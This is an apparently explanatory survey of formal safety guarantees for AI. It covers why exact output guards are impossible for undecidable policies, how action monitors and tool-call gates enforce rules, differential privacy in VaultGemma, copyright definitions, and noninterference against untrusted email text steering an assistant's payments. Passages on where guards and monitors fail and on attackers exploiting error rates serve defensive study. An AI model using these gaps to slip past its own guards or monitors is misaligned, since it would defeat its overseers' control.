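A newer proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), lets people describe the harmful event in natural language and has an AI system consider several interpretations of the description. Its theorems bound how much deployment can raise the probability of that event. The paper argues that the description need not be perfect, but the bound does not cover harms that the description leaves out.

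### Young's argument that specifications of harm are incomplete

Robin Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. A shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), summarises the theorem. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty S removes. If H(O) is above zero and harm is defined outside the specification, the theorem states that

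I(O; S) < H(O)

Young derives this strict inequality from the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about its source. But the data processing inequality only gives "less than or equal to". Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result. The toss is external to the note and has 1 bit of entropy, yet the note captures the whole bit. Being defined outside the specification is therefore not enough for the strict inequality, which requires some uncertainty that the specification cannot remove.

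Disagreement between people is one possible source of such uncertainty. Let X be a description of a case, and let the specification give its verdict on the basis of X alone. If X does not settle whether the case is harmful, then

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) - H(O | X) < H(O)

Suppose that half of all labels are "harmful", but people split 90% to 10% on every case. H(O) is 1 bit and H(O | X) is 0.47 bits, so no specification can capture more than 0.53 bits. A fuller description of the case, including who is asking, might reduce the disagreement and raise the limit.

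We can also infer little about safety from incompleteness in this sense. Young proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. A specification that forbids every answer scores 0, although it permits no harmful ones. One that reverses every correct verdict scores 1 when H(O | X) is zero, because its verdicts determine the true ones exactly. A certificate usually needs only a one-sided guarantee that it never accepts a harmful answer, which the theorem does not rule out. The practical difficulty is providing that guarantee without forbidding too many harmless answers.

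*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states its assumptions more precisely. It proves that a reward function (the score an AI agent tries to maximise) must contain a minimum amount of information about people's true preferences to be safe. One assumption is that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one nerve agent is dangerous would then reveal nothing about another, whereas real harms have patterns that a short rule can capture.

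### Where the programme stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, originally led by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. ARIA first planned to support a general-purpose system that would combine frontier AI with formal guarantees, but its *Safeguarded AI* lists that part as cancelled. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so building better tools for them made more sense than funding specialised systems.

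In 2026, the programme changed leadership, and ARIA shifted the main focus of its applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work. Its example applications include software verification, hardware security and the control of physical systems. ARIA attributes the change to AI progress, not to the difficulty of defining harm. Still, software and hardware are easier targets than chatbots, because engineers can often state exactly what a program or circuit must do.

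## Deciding whether a rule about meaning can be enforced exactly

Word lists, learned judges and logical translations all make some mistakes about meaning. Whether better engineering could remove them all depends on whether the rule is precisely defined and whether an algorithm can check it. People often confuse these two questions.

A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer on whether a given text belongs to the set. A set can have an exact definition without being decidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difference with a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The rule "this program must never open the safe" is clear, but the program obeys it only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved or refuted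 the conjecture, although it has no counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

Someone may settle this one case, but no single algorithm gets every case right for an undecidable set. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, counts an objective as formally specified if it has a mathematical definition, even if no algorithm can compute it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also separates definition from solvability, arguing first that alignment has no clear definition and then that it would be unsolvable in general even with one.

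| Rule | Exact definition? | Can an algorithm check every case? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer does not contain the word "nitroglycerin" | Yes | Yes |
| The program never deletes a file | Yes | No |
| The answer gives no weapons uplift | Not yet | No answer until someone defines the rule |

### When an exact guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a rule about a model's answers can be enforced without errors. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, with all other texts permitted. A guard is an algorithm that receives a prompt and an answer, always halts, and either blocks the answer or passes it. An exact guard blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. A guard can easily meet just one of these two requirements by blocking everything or passing everything.

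Their theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite text. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is immediate: if an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on each answer. The other direction shows that an exact guard would itself provide such an algorithm:

1. Suppose that an exact guard exists, and take any text w. The aim is to find out whether w is forbidden.
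2. The guard needs a prompt as well as an answer. Try every combination of a prompt and a setting of the model's random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with w. Because the guard is exact, it blocks w if w is forbidden and passes it otherwise.
4. These steps give the correct verdict on any text, so the policy is decidable.

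If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. Suppose a guard were wrong about only three texts. Adding a list of those three texts with the correct verdicts would make it exact, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted text must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

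A more capable guard does not avoid this result, because the proof applies to any algorithm, including a language model. Randomness does not help either, because every randomised guard that always halts is wrong at least half the time on some answer. If no algorithm can list all the permitted texts, a model that has been trained to write nothing else will still leave out infinitely many of them.

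### From banned phrases to harmful instructions

Amer and colleagues apply the theorem to four kinds of policy, starting with banned phrasings. A program can read a text once from left to right and check whether it contains a phrase from a finite list, so the policy is decidable and an exact guard exists. Such a policy can depend on some context, for example by banning one word unless another immediately follows it. Rules about correctly nested brackets are also decidable, though they need a more powerful kind of program.

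The next policy forbids false statements of arithmetic, meaning statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication. If this policy were decidable, a program could list exactly the true statements. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce this list. The policy is therefore undecidable, even though every statement is either true or false. It would be decidable if the statements used only addition.

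Gödel's theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence of arithmetic, so mathematicians can still settle particular ones. In November 2026, for example, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that can be restated as a sentence of arithmetic.

The third kind of policy classifies programs by what they do when they run. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always do this. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "never stops". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists.

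A policy against programs that delete files inherits the problem:

1. Take any program M for which someone wants to know whether it stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs M without letting it affect anything outside, and then deletes a file.
3. The new program deletes a file if and only if M stops.
4. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program deletes files would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

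Rice's theorem generalises this argument. The version that Amer and colleagues prove covers every policy that judges programs only by their actions and that forbids some programs and permits others. Such a policy either permits or forbids a program that does nothing. The proof then replaces "deletes a file" in step 2 with the behaviour of some program that the policy treats the opposite way. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply Rice's theorem to the outputs of language models.

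A general method can often confirm that a program violates a rule or that it complies, but only one of the two. If a program ever deletes a file, running it for long enough will reveal the deletion, but no amount of running can prove that a program will never delete one. Pérez-Acle shows that the requirement to answer every request eventually is harder, because no general method can confirm either compliance or violation. After any finite time, a missing answer may still arrive, and other requests remain untested. By contrast, "deletes no file within 1,000 steps" is decidable, because a checker can run the program for 1,000 steps.

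The last policy concerns harm that an answer causes through its recipient. Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A message to this recipient can describe the program from step 2 above, so no algorithm can always tell which messages lead to a harmful action. Amer and colleagues state that this result is "not a theorem about persuasion". It would apply to a person only if that person could execute every program faithfully, but people forget, misread and give up. An AI agent that sometimes follows instructions in documents it reads does not necessarily meet this condition either.

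### Length limits and time limits

Every deployed model has a limit on the length of its answers, so it cannot produce every text and the theorem does not apply to it directly. The set of possible answers is finite, so an exact guard could store the correct verdict for each one in a table.

Such a table exists for every policy and every length limit, but for an undecidable policy no algorithm can construct it from the limit alone. If one could, we could build the table for any text's length and look up whether the text is forbidden. Some tables would also have to contain answers that nobody knows. The Goldbach program fits into a few hundred characters, so an exact table for programs of that length would have to settle the conjecture. There are also far too many texts of even 100 tokens to list.

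Limiting a program's memory also makes questions about its behavior decidable, but not practical to answer. A program with m bits of memory and no further input must stop or return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, so a checker could run it for that long and see everything it will do. But with only 300 bits, that limit is about 10^90 steps.

A time limit helps more, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right cannot be much faster than running the program. If the rule covers the first T steps, a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes well before T, the program has time to make the verdict false. The checker must therefore use almost the whole time limit on this program. A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some cases undecided.

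*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. It also describes a setting in which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones.

### Average errors and attackers

Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. Suppose a finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99% of a model's answers. A guard could allow the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden answer through, and it would block a permitted answer less than 1% of the time. Amer and colleagues point out that such a guard exists for every policy and any error rate above zero, although again no general method can construct it.

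Pérez-Acle measured how often a simple test fails on 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% of which performed a forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden happened. Among the longest programs, the test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones when it ran them for 8 steps and 0.2% when it ran them for 32. With 128 steps or more, it missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs rarely delay their first violation, so these results do not apply to programs that someone writes to defeat the test.

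A low average error also gives little protection against attackers. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden answer half the time. A million uses then include about 500 successful attacks, even if the guard is almost perfect on ordinary requests. The same calculation applies to decidable policies, because a poorly engineered guard can fail on those too.

### Proofs for particular programs

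Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. Amer and colleagues cite the verified core of an operating system as an example. Engineers can also restrict which programs they accept. The eBPF system accepts extensions to an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

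According to Pérez-Acle, a guard of this kind can work without classifying every program, as long as it has a decidable set that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If a company only needs to run programs from a short approved list, that list is enough. However, the guard also rejects safe programs outside that set. In an exhaustive test on tiny model machines, the simplest rule rejected any machine that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part that never ran. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

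### Monitors that stop actions

A guard must judge a program before it runs, while a monitor checks each action just before it happens. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. This is easy to decide for a rule against deleting files. The monitor stops the program if its next action is to delete a file and otherwise lets it run, so it prevents every deletion and never stops a program that obeys the rule. No guard could sort the same programs correctly by reading their code.

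The monitor is exact only if someone has specified the forbidden actions and it can observe and stop every one. It loses its advantage over the guard when the harmful action is delivering a text, because it then has the guard's original problem of deciding whether the text is forbidden before anyone receives it.

AI agents that act through software tools often meet these conditions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that allow or block each tool call before it takes effect. A gate can enforce a policy exactly if every violation happens at some definite step and the gate can recognise that step from the history and the proposed action. Three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments show what this requires:

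- "Never pay any recipient more than a fixed total per day" is enforceable. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks a payment that would exceed the cap.
- "Follow every payment with a confirmation eventually" is not enforceable. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot know whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot take the money back later.
- "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is enforceable only if something can always recognise personal data. In practice, a judge with some error rate has to do this.

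The third rule governs a named action, sending an email, but whether an email breaks the rule depends on what its text means. A harmful-content policy for a chatbot has the same weakness.

### Accuracy and trust

A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid false verdicts, but only by leaving some cases undecided. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show that people can sometimes settle such a case themselves. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

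The main proof concerns whether programs halt, and the paper extends the result to harmful behaviour. A simple version uses a checker that always finishes and does nothing harmful itself:

1. Write a program C that runs the checker on C's own code. If the verdict is "harmless", C deletes a file. Otherwise, C stops.
2. The verdict "harmless" would be false, because C would then delete a file. The verdict "harmful" would also be false, because C would stop without deleting anything.
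3. An accurate checker must therefore answer "don't know", and C stops without doing any harm.
4. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow these steps and conclude that C is harmless, which the checker itself can never report.

Programs of this kind can be short. Pérez-Acle wrote closely related ones for four simple checkers, and each program had fewer than 1,400 characters. A developer could add C to the checker as a special case, but the improved checker would have its own version of C.

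The result depends on strict definitions. Trust here means assuming that the checker never makes a mistake, so a person who only considers it very reliable has no proof that C is harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that the system may still solve a vast number of useful problems. The practical effect on a safety filter may be small, because the filter can block any program it cannot classify, and few users need a program like C.

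### Definition before computation for weapons uplift

None of these theorems shows that "never gives weapons uplift" is undecidable. Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a given set of texts, and nobody has specified that set for uplift. Uplift would also need a separate set for each recipient and baseline.

Suppose someone fixed the recipient, the baseline, the date and a maximum length, and then specified which answers count as uplift. The forbidden answers would form a finite set, which is always decidable. The hard part would be deciding which answers belong in it. Two experts could agree on everything an answer contains and still disagree about whether it helps too much, and more computing power would not resolve that disagreement. The Goldbach program is different because everyone agrees on what it means to open the safe, and the uncertainty is about what the program will do.

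Under some definitions, computation could still prevent exact enforcement. If an answer includes a program, the answer's effect may depend on behaviour that is hard to predict from the code. A definition based on banned phrases would avoid this problem but miss dangerous instructions worded differently. The definition therefore determines both whether exact enforcement is possible and whether it would be useful.

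A precise definition can still be the wrong one. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in the proof assistant Lean. For whole numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 6 - 20 equals 0. The misleading version uses such a subtraction in place of an exact equality, so the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checks accepted the result, although the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers tested. The proof was valid, but the statement it proved was not Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone can find this error by adding 3 and 3, but there is no agreed standard for checking a definition of uplift.

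Part of the risk may be easier to control with rules about specific actions. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed approval before it acts. A DNA synthesis company could require a recorded screening result before its machine starts an order, and a monitor could enforce that step exactly. The screening could still be wrong, and the monitor would not cover a chatbot that explains a dangerous procedure.

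For rules about the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, stated along with the expected use and the kind of attacker. To measure that rate for uplift, someone still has to decide which answers count as errors.

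## Using differential privacy as a model for defining guarantees about meaning

Weapons uplift has no exact definition, and for a long time privacy didn't either. A statistical agency that publishes the average income in a town wants readers to learn about the town, but not about anyone who lives there. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful databases cannot meet this standard in general, because readers may have outside knowledge.

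### Why no useful database meets Dalenius's standard

Dwork and Naor illustrate the proof with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose her exact height is sensitive and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height, but can calculate it from the published average, even if Gross isn't in the database.

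The general proof constructs such a hint for almost any secret. A version with single digits goes as follows:

1. The secret is the digit 7. From the published statistics, readers can work out another digit that nobody could have predicted, for example 5.
2. The hint is the last digit of their sum. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the hint is 2.
3. Someone who has only the hint learns nothing, because every value of the secret is still equally likely.
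4. Someone who also has the statistics can subtract 5 from 12 and recover the 7.

Publishing approximate figures doesn't prevent this, because the full proof also covers noisy statistics. Dwork and Naor admit that the hint is contrived, but it works whenever readers learn something new from the database, which is the purpose of publishing data.

Cryptographers had already achieved something that sounds almost identical, called semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s. It means that an attacker can't work out anything about a message from its encrypted form that they couldn't work out without it. This is hard to prove directly because it covers every attacker and every fact they might want to know, so cryptographers use an equivalent test. An attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and guesses which one it is. Cryptographers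 proved that an encryption scheme is semantically secure if and only if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance on this test, so a proof about pairs of messages covers everything an attacker might learn.

Encryption can meet this standard because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A key can't solve the problem for a database, because the same reader is supposed to learn the average height but not Gross's height.

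### The definition

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, kept the idea of an indistinguishability test but applied it to pairs of databases. Their definition is now called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

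Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 1, no outcome can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If ε is 0, the output cannot depend on the data.

For example, suppose 1,300 people in a database smoke. Without one of them, the count would be 1,299. The algorithm adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published figure is typically off by about 1, or less than 0.1%. Every possible figure is at most 2.72 times as likely under one count as under the other, so readers can't confidently tell which database produced it. If one person can change the true answer by more than 1, the noise has to be proportionally larger.

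The definition limits the ratio between output probabilities because limiting only their difference would allow an algorithm that exposes someone every time it runs. For example, an algorithm could publish the full record of one person chosen at random from a database of a million. Changing one record affects the output only one time in a million, so the two output distributions differ very little. The algorithm fails the ratio test because a person's record has some chance of being published if it is in the database and none if it is not.

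Cryptographers can make leakage negligible, but we can't do that when releasing useful statistics from a database. We can turn any database of n people into any other by changing one record at a time. If ε were far below 1/n, even changing all n records would barely affect the output, and the statistics would be useless. Someone therefore has to choose how much leakage to accept.

Differential privacy is a relational property, like the two-run definitions used for information flow. Designers prove it for the algorithm and choose the noise to make the proof work. A network verifier, by contrast, usually has to analyse an already trained network.

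### What epsilon means for a reader's beliefs

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain person's record is in the database, or odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1, the published output is at most e times as likely with the record as it would be without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds can rise to at most e/9 = 0.302, a probability of 0.302/1.302, or about 23%. The probability can also fall to about 4%. The 10% could rise to 11% with ε = 0.1, to 45% with ε = 2 and to 94% with ε = 5. This calculation assumes that the reader's beliefs about everyone else's records do not depend on whether this record is present.

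Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, removed that assumption by changing the comparison. They compare what a reader believes after seeing the output with what the reader would have believed if the algorithm had run without one person's data. Under differential privacy with a small ε, these beliefs are close, whichever person's data is left out and whatever else the reader knows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also prove a converse for small ε, so the inequality and the statement about beliefs are essentially equivalent. However, their bound on the difference is uninformative at ε = 1, where it exceeds the largest possible difference.

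Their example of a smoking study shows what the definition does not protect against. An insurer learns from the study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises the premiums of every smoker, including Alice. Dalenius's standard would count this as a breach, because the insurer has learned something about Alice's health. Differential privacy permits it, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion without her data. The definition limits only how much including her data can change the probability of an outcome. If the insurer had a 50% chance of raising her premium without her record, then at ε = 0.1 including it could increase that chance to at most about 55%.

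This is a real concession, because the higher premium costs Alice the same either way. But hiding the link between smoking and disease would defeat the purpose of the study, and Alice may benefit from the finding if it persuades her to stop smoking.

### Why the guarantee survives repeated use

Exact statistics that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. Suppose a village publishes the number of residents with diabetes and also the number excluding Alice. Subtracting one from the other reveals whether Alice has diabetes. The lecture notes *Properties of DP* (2021) therefore require that something secure in isolation remain secure when other algorithms run alongside it.

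Differential privacy meets this requirement through composition. If two answers each have ε = 0.5, the ratios multiply, so together they satisfy the definition with ε = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The ε values add in this way even if a reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues describe ε as a "privacy budget" that a series of questions uses up.

Another property is post-processing. Gaboardi explains in *Differential Privacy* that applying any function to a private output leaves the guarantee intact. Readers can combine a published figure with other sources or analyse it later with better software without weakening the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original data.

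The guarantee weakens for groups, because the limit becomes kε when k people's records change together. For a family of four and ε = 1, an outcome can be up to e^4 (about 55) times as likely with their data as without it. Some weakening is necessary because statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups.

### The unit of privacy in text

In a medical database, each patient usually has one record. Text has no such obvious unit, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, point out. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie that Alice is getting divorced. The choice of unit determines what someone removes in the comparison:

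| Unit removed | What can still reveal the divorce |
|---|---|
| One word or sentence | The rest of the messages |
| Everything Alice wrote | Bob's question about custody and his message to Charlie |
| Every conversation that includes Alice | Bob's message to Charlie |
| The secret itself | Nothing, if someone has found every reference to it |

Only the last unit matches what Alice would want. But "secret-level" privacy requires someone to decide which texts refer to a secret. Differential privacy was attractive partly because it avoids such decisions, since its guarantee holds whatever a record contains.

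Sometimes the person at risk has contributed no text. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee shared his wife's social security number. Group guarantees don't help much with widely shared secrets either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for about a year before publication. With ε = 0.1 for each journalist, the combined limit for 300 would be 30, which allows a probability ratio of about 10 trillion.

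Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy is better than no protection, and that it suits data such as one person's search history. They note that actual leakage is often lower than the proven limit. For general text, they recommend training only on material that people intended to make public.

### What VaultGemma guarantees

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. For each update, the training algorithm calculates how every text sequence in a batch would change the model, caps each sequence's contribution and adds random noise. Training took 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences each, and the team calculated a limit on the total privacy loss across all updates.

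The resulting guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, where δ is a small probability added to the right-hand side of the definition. If we ignore δ, someone who starts with a 10% belief that a particular sequence was in the training data could end with at most a 45% belief. Because of post-processing, this limit applies however many prompts they try, and even if they inspect the model's weights.

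However, the guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to people, documents or secrets. Training splits long documents across sequences and can pack several short documents into one sequence. It may also sample the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately under the guarantee. For a sequence that appears seven times, the limit would be ε = 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million.

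A meaningful guarantee also needs a small δ. Publishing one random record out of n satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so Kasiviswanathan and Smith recommend keeping δ below about ε²/n and require a slightly stricter limit in their theorem. If VaultGemma's training used its full dataset of 13 trillion tokens, n was about 12.7 billion sequences and 1/n was about 7.9 × 10^-11. The stated δ is larger than that, so the published ε and δ alone would not rule out an algorithm that reveals one random sequence in full. VaultGemma's noisy updates don't work like that, and its real protection is probably better than ε and δ imply.

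The team also tested for memorisation on about a million training samples. They gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or within an edit distance of 10%. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model and the non-private Gemma 3 showed some. But this test compares wording, so it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased.

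Privacy reduced the model's usefulness. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. The team describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a loss of factual accuracy, with average scores on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3. One likely reason is that the training algorithm treats a fact found in only a few sequences much like a secret and limits the influence of both.

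That study, from September 2026, still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has also fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using differential privacy. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The library's developers warn that correct implementations are difficult to build and audit within existing training software, and an error could invalidate the guarantee without visibly changing the model.

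### Near access-freeness and copyright

Copyright is another vague standard that researchers have tried to define by comparing two models. Under US law, proving infringement requires showing that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model p with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, prompt x and output y,

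p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Suppose the safe model would produce something similar to a certain story with probability 10^-30. With k = 20, p would do so with probability at most about 10^-24.

The definition resembles differential privacy but applies only to outputs, so a model could store all its training texts in its weights and still satisfy it. Vyas and colleagues think this is appropriate because privacy and copyright have different goals. Revealing a diagnosis violates privacy however the model words it, while copyright protects only the particular way ideas are expressed.

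They also describe a way to build such a model without adding noise. The method splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains one model on each half. For every possible output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, and it rescales the results to add up to 1. If the lower probabilities add up to 0.25, rescaling multiplies them by 4, so k = 2 for that prompt.

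Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this method can fail on a single prompt. Suppose the first model always answers a description of a story's ideas with the story itself, while the second would write that story with a probability of only 10^-30. The first model gives every other output a probability of zero, so only the story is left, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but k is now about 100 and the limit on the probability of copying is 1, so the theorem no longer rules out copying.

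A small k for every prompt does not solve the problem either, because the guarantee doesn't limit what a user can collect over many prompts. In a simplified version of Cohen's proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit, 0 or 1. A second model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of its training data. The second model gives the correct bit with probability 1 instead of 0.5, so it satisfies the definition with k = 1. Yet a user who asks for every bit in order gets the entire dataset word for word.

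These are specially designed models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in many ordinary settings. There is also practical evidence against it, cited in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026). Segal and colleagues extracted material from models with this kind of protection and found that the guarantees can be numerically uninformative.

Lawyers have raised different objections, which Cohen summarises. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that copying a work from one source still infringes even if the defendant would otherwise have copied it from another. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, because privacy-based definitions restrict lawful uses such as quotation under fair use and miss protected text that appears in many training documents. Cohen agrees with both points but still sees value in a condition strict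 enough to prevent infringement.

### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative compares everything a user does in two situations. In the real one, the user works with a model trained on all the data. In the "clean room", the training data excludes a given work and everything derived from it. A user is blameless if their probability of copying in the clean room is at most a small number β. The guarantee limits the probability that a blameless user copies a protected work in the real situation.

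Differential privacy provides such a guarantee if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any protected work. If the data gives access to N protected works, the probability of copying is at most

(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000, β = 10^-9 and a negligible δ, the bound is about 3%. With β = 10^-6 it is above 1, which makes it useless. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve one of these two values of β, but nobody can check whether a particular user has. Cohen also considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, though one with tens of thousands of items might be feasible for fine-tuning.

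### The choices that made a definition possible

| Definition | Situations compared | Unit | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The algorithm runs with and without a record | One record | The values of ε add up |
| Near access-freeness | Models trained with and without access to a work | One work and one prompt | No useful limit over many prompts |
| Clean-room protection | A user works with each of two models | One work and everything derived from it | Covers all of the user's prompts |

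The decisive step was to compare two situations, which replaced "reveals nothing" with "reveals little more than it would have otherwise". Nobody had to list which facts are private or predict what readers already know. Alice's higher premium is not a breach under this definition, because it occurs in both situations. Any guarantee that borrows the method will also leave out harms that occur in both situations, and for dangerous knowledge those may be the harms that matter most.

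Naming the unit makes the comparison exact, but choosing the unit can require the judgment about meaning that the rest of the definition avoids. The choice is easy when each patient has one record. Protecting Alice's divorce requires finding every text that refers to it, and a golden dataset requires deciding which works derive from which. A proof can be correct even when the chosen unit protects nobody's actual secret.

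Near access-freeness has no number that adds up over uses, so its limit on each answer doesn't limit what someone can assemble from many answers. If it had one, every use would count against a total, and whoever runs the system would have to set a maximum for that total in advance.

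## Using noninterference to guarantee what information can influence

Differential privacy allows one person's record to change the output a little. Noninterference, an older definition that also compares two situations, allows no change at all. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982. Run a system twice with the same public inputs but different secret inputs. If the public outputs always match, nobody can learn anything about the secrets from them. In symbols, for every public input l and every pair of secret inputs h and h′,

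out(f(l, h)) = out(f(l, h′))

where f is the system and out keeps only the outputs that the observer can see. The same comparison works for untrusted inputs. If the outputs match however the untrusted input changes, whoever wrote that input has no influence on them.

For example, suppose someone asks an AI assistant to pay this month's electricity bill, which arrives by email. Anyone can send an email, so its text is untrusted. The assistant can also see the user's bank balance, which is secret. Two versions of noninterference apply:

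| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between the runs | The email | The bank balance |
| Stays the same | The request, the address book and the balance | The request, the address book and the email |
| Must match | The payee | Everything the sender of the email can see |

An assistant meets the integrity version of noninterference if it takes the payee from the user's address book, but not if it copies an account number from the email. Even if that number is correct, a different email would change the payee. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that a false account number can misdirect a payment even if the assistant carries out exactly the steps the user intended.

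Noninterference doesn't require the payee to be correct. An assistant that always pays the water company satisfies the integrity version, much as a classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity examples.

### Why the definition compares two runs

Suppose the assistant's log shows a payment of $80 to City Power. The assistant may have found the payee in the address book, or it may have copied the name from an email that happened to be genuine. The log would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires another run with a different email. By contrast, a single log can show a violation of "never pay more than $500".

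Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperties for requirements on a whole set of runs. Noninterference, a relational property, is one of these.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, show how this affects the review of add-ons for AI agents. Their example is an email tool that comes with written instructions telling the model how to compose a message. Two versions of the tool have identical code, but the instructions in one specify a fixed template, while those in the other make the message depend on a secret. If a review produces the same evidence for both versions, a sound reviewer cannot exempt either from run-time checks. PACE therefore checks each tool call just before it takes effect, when the actual arguments are available. Li and colleagues do not claim that these checks achieve noninterference.

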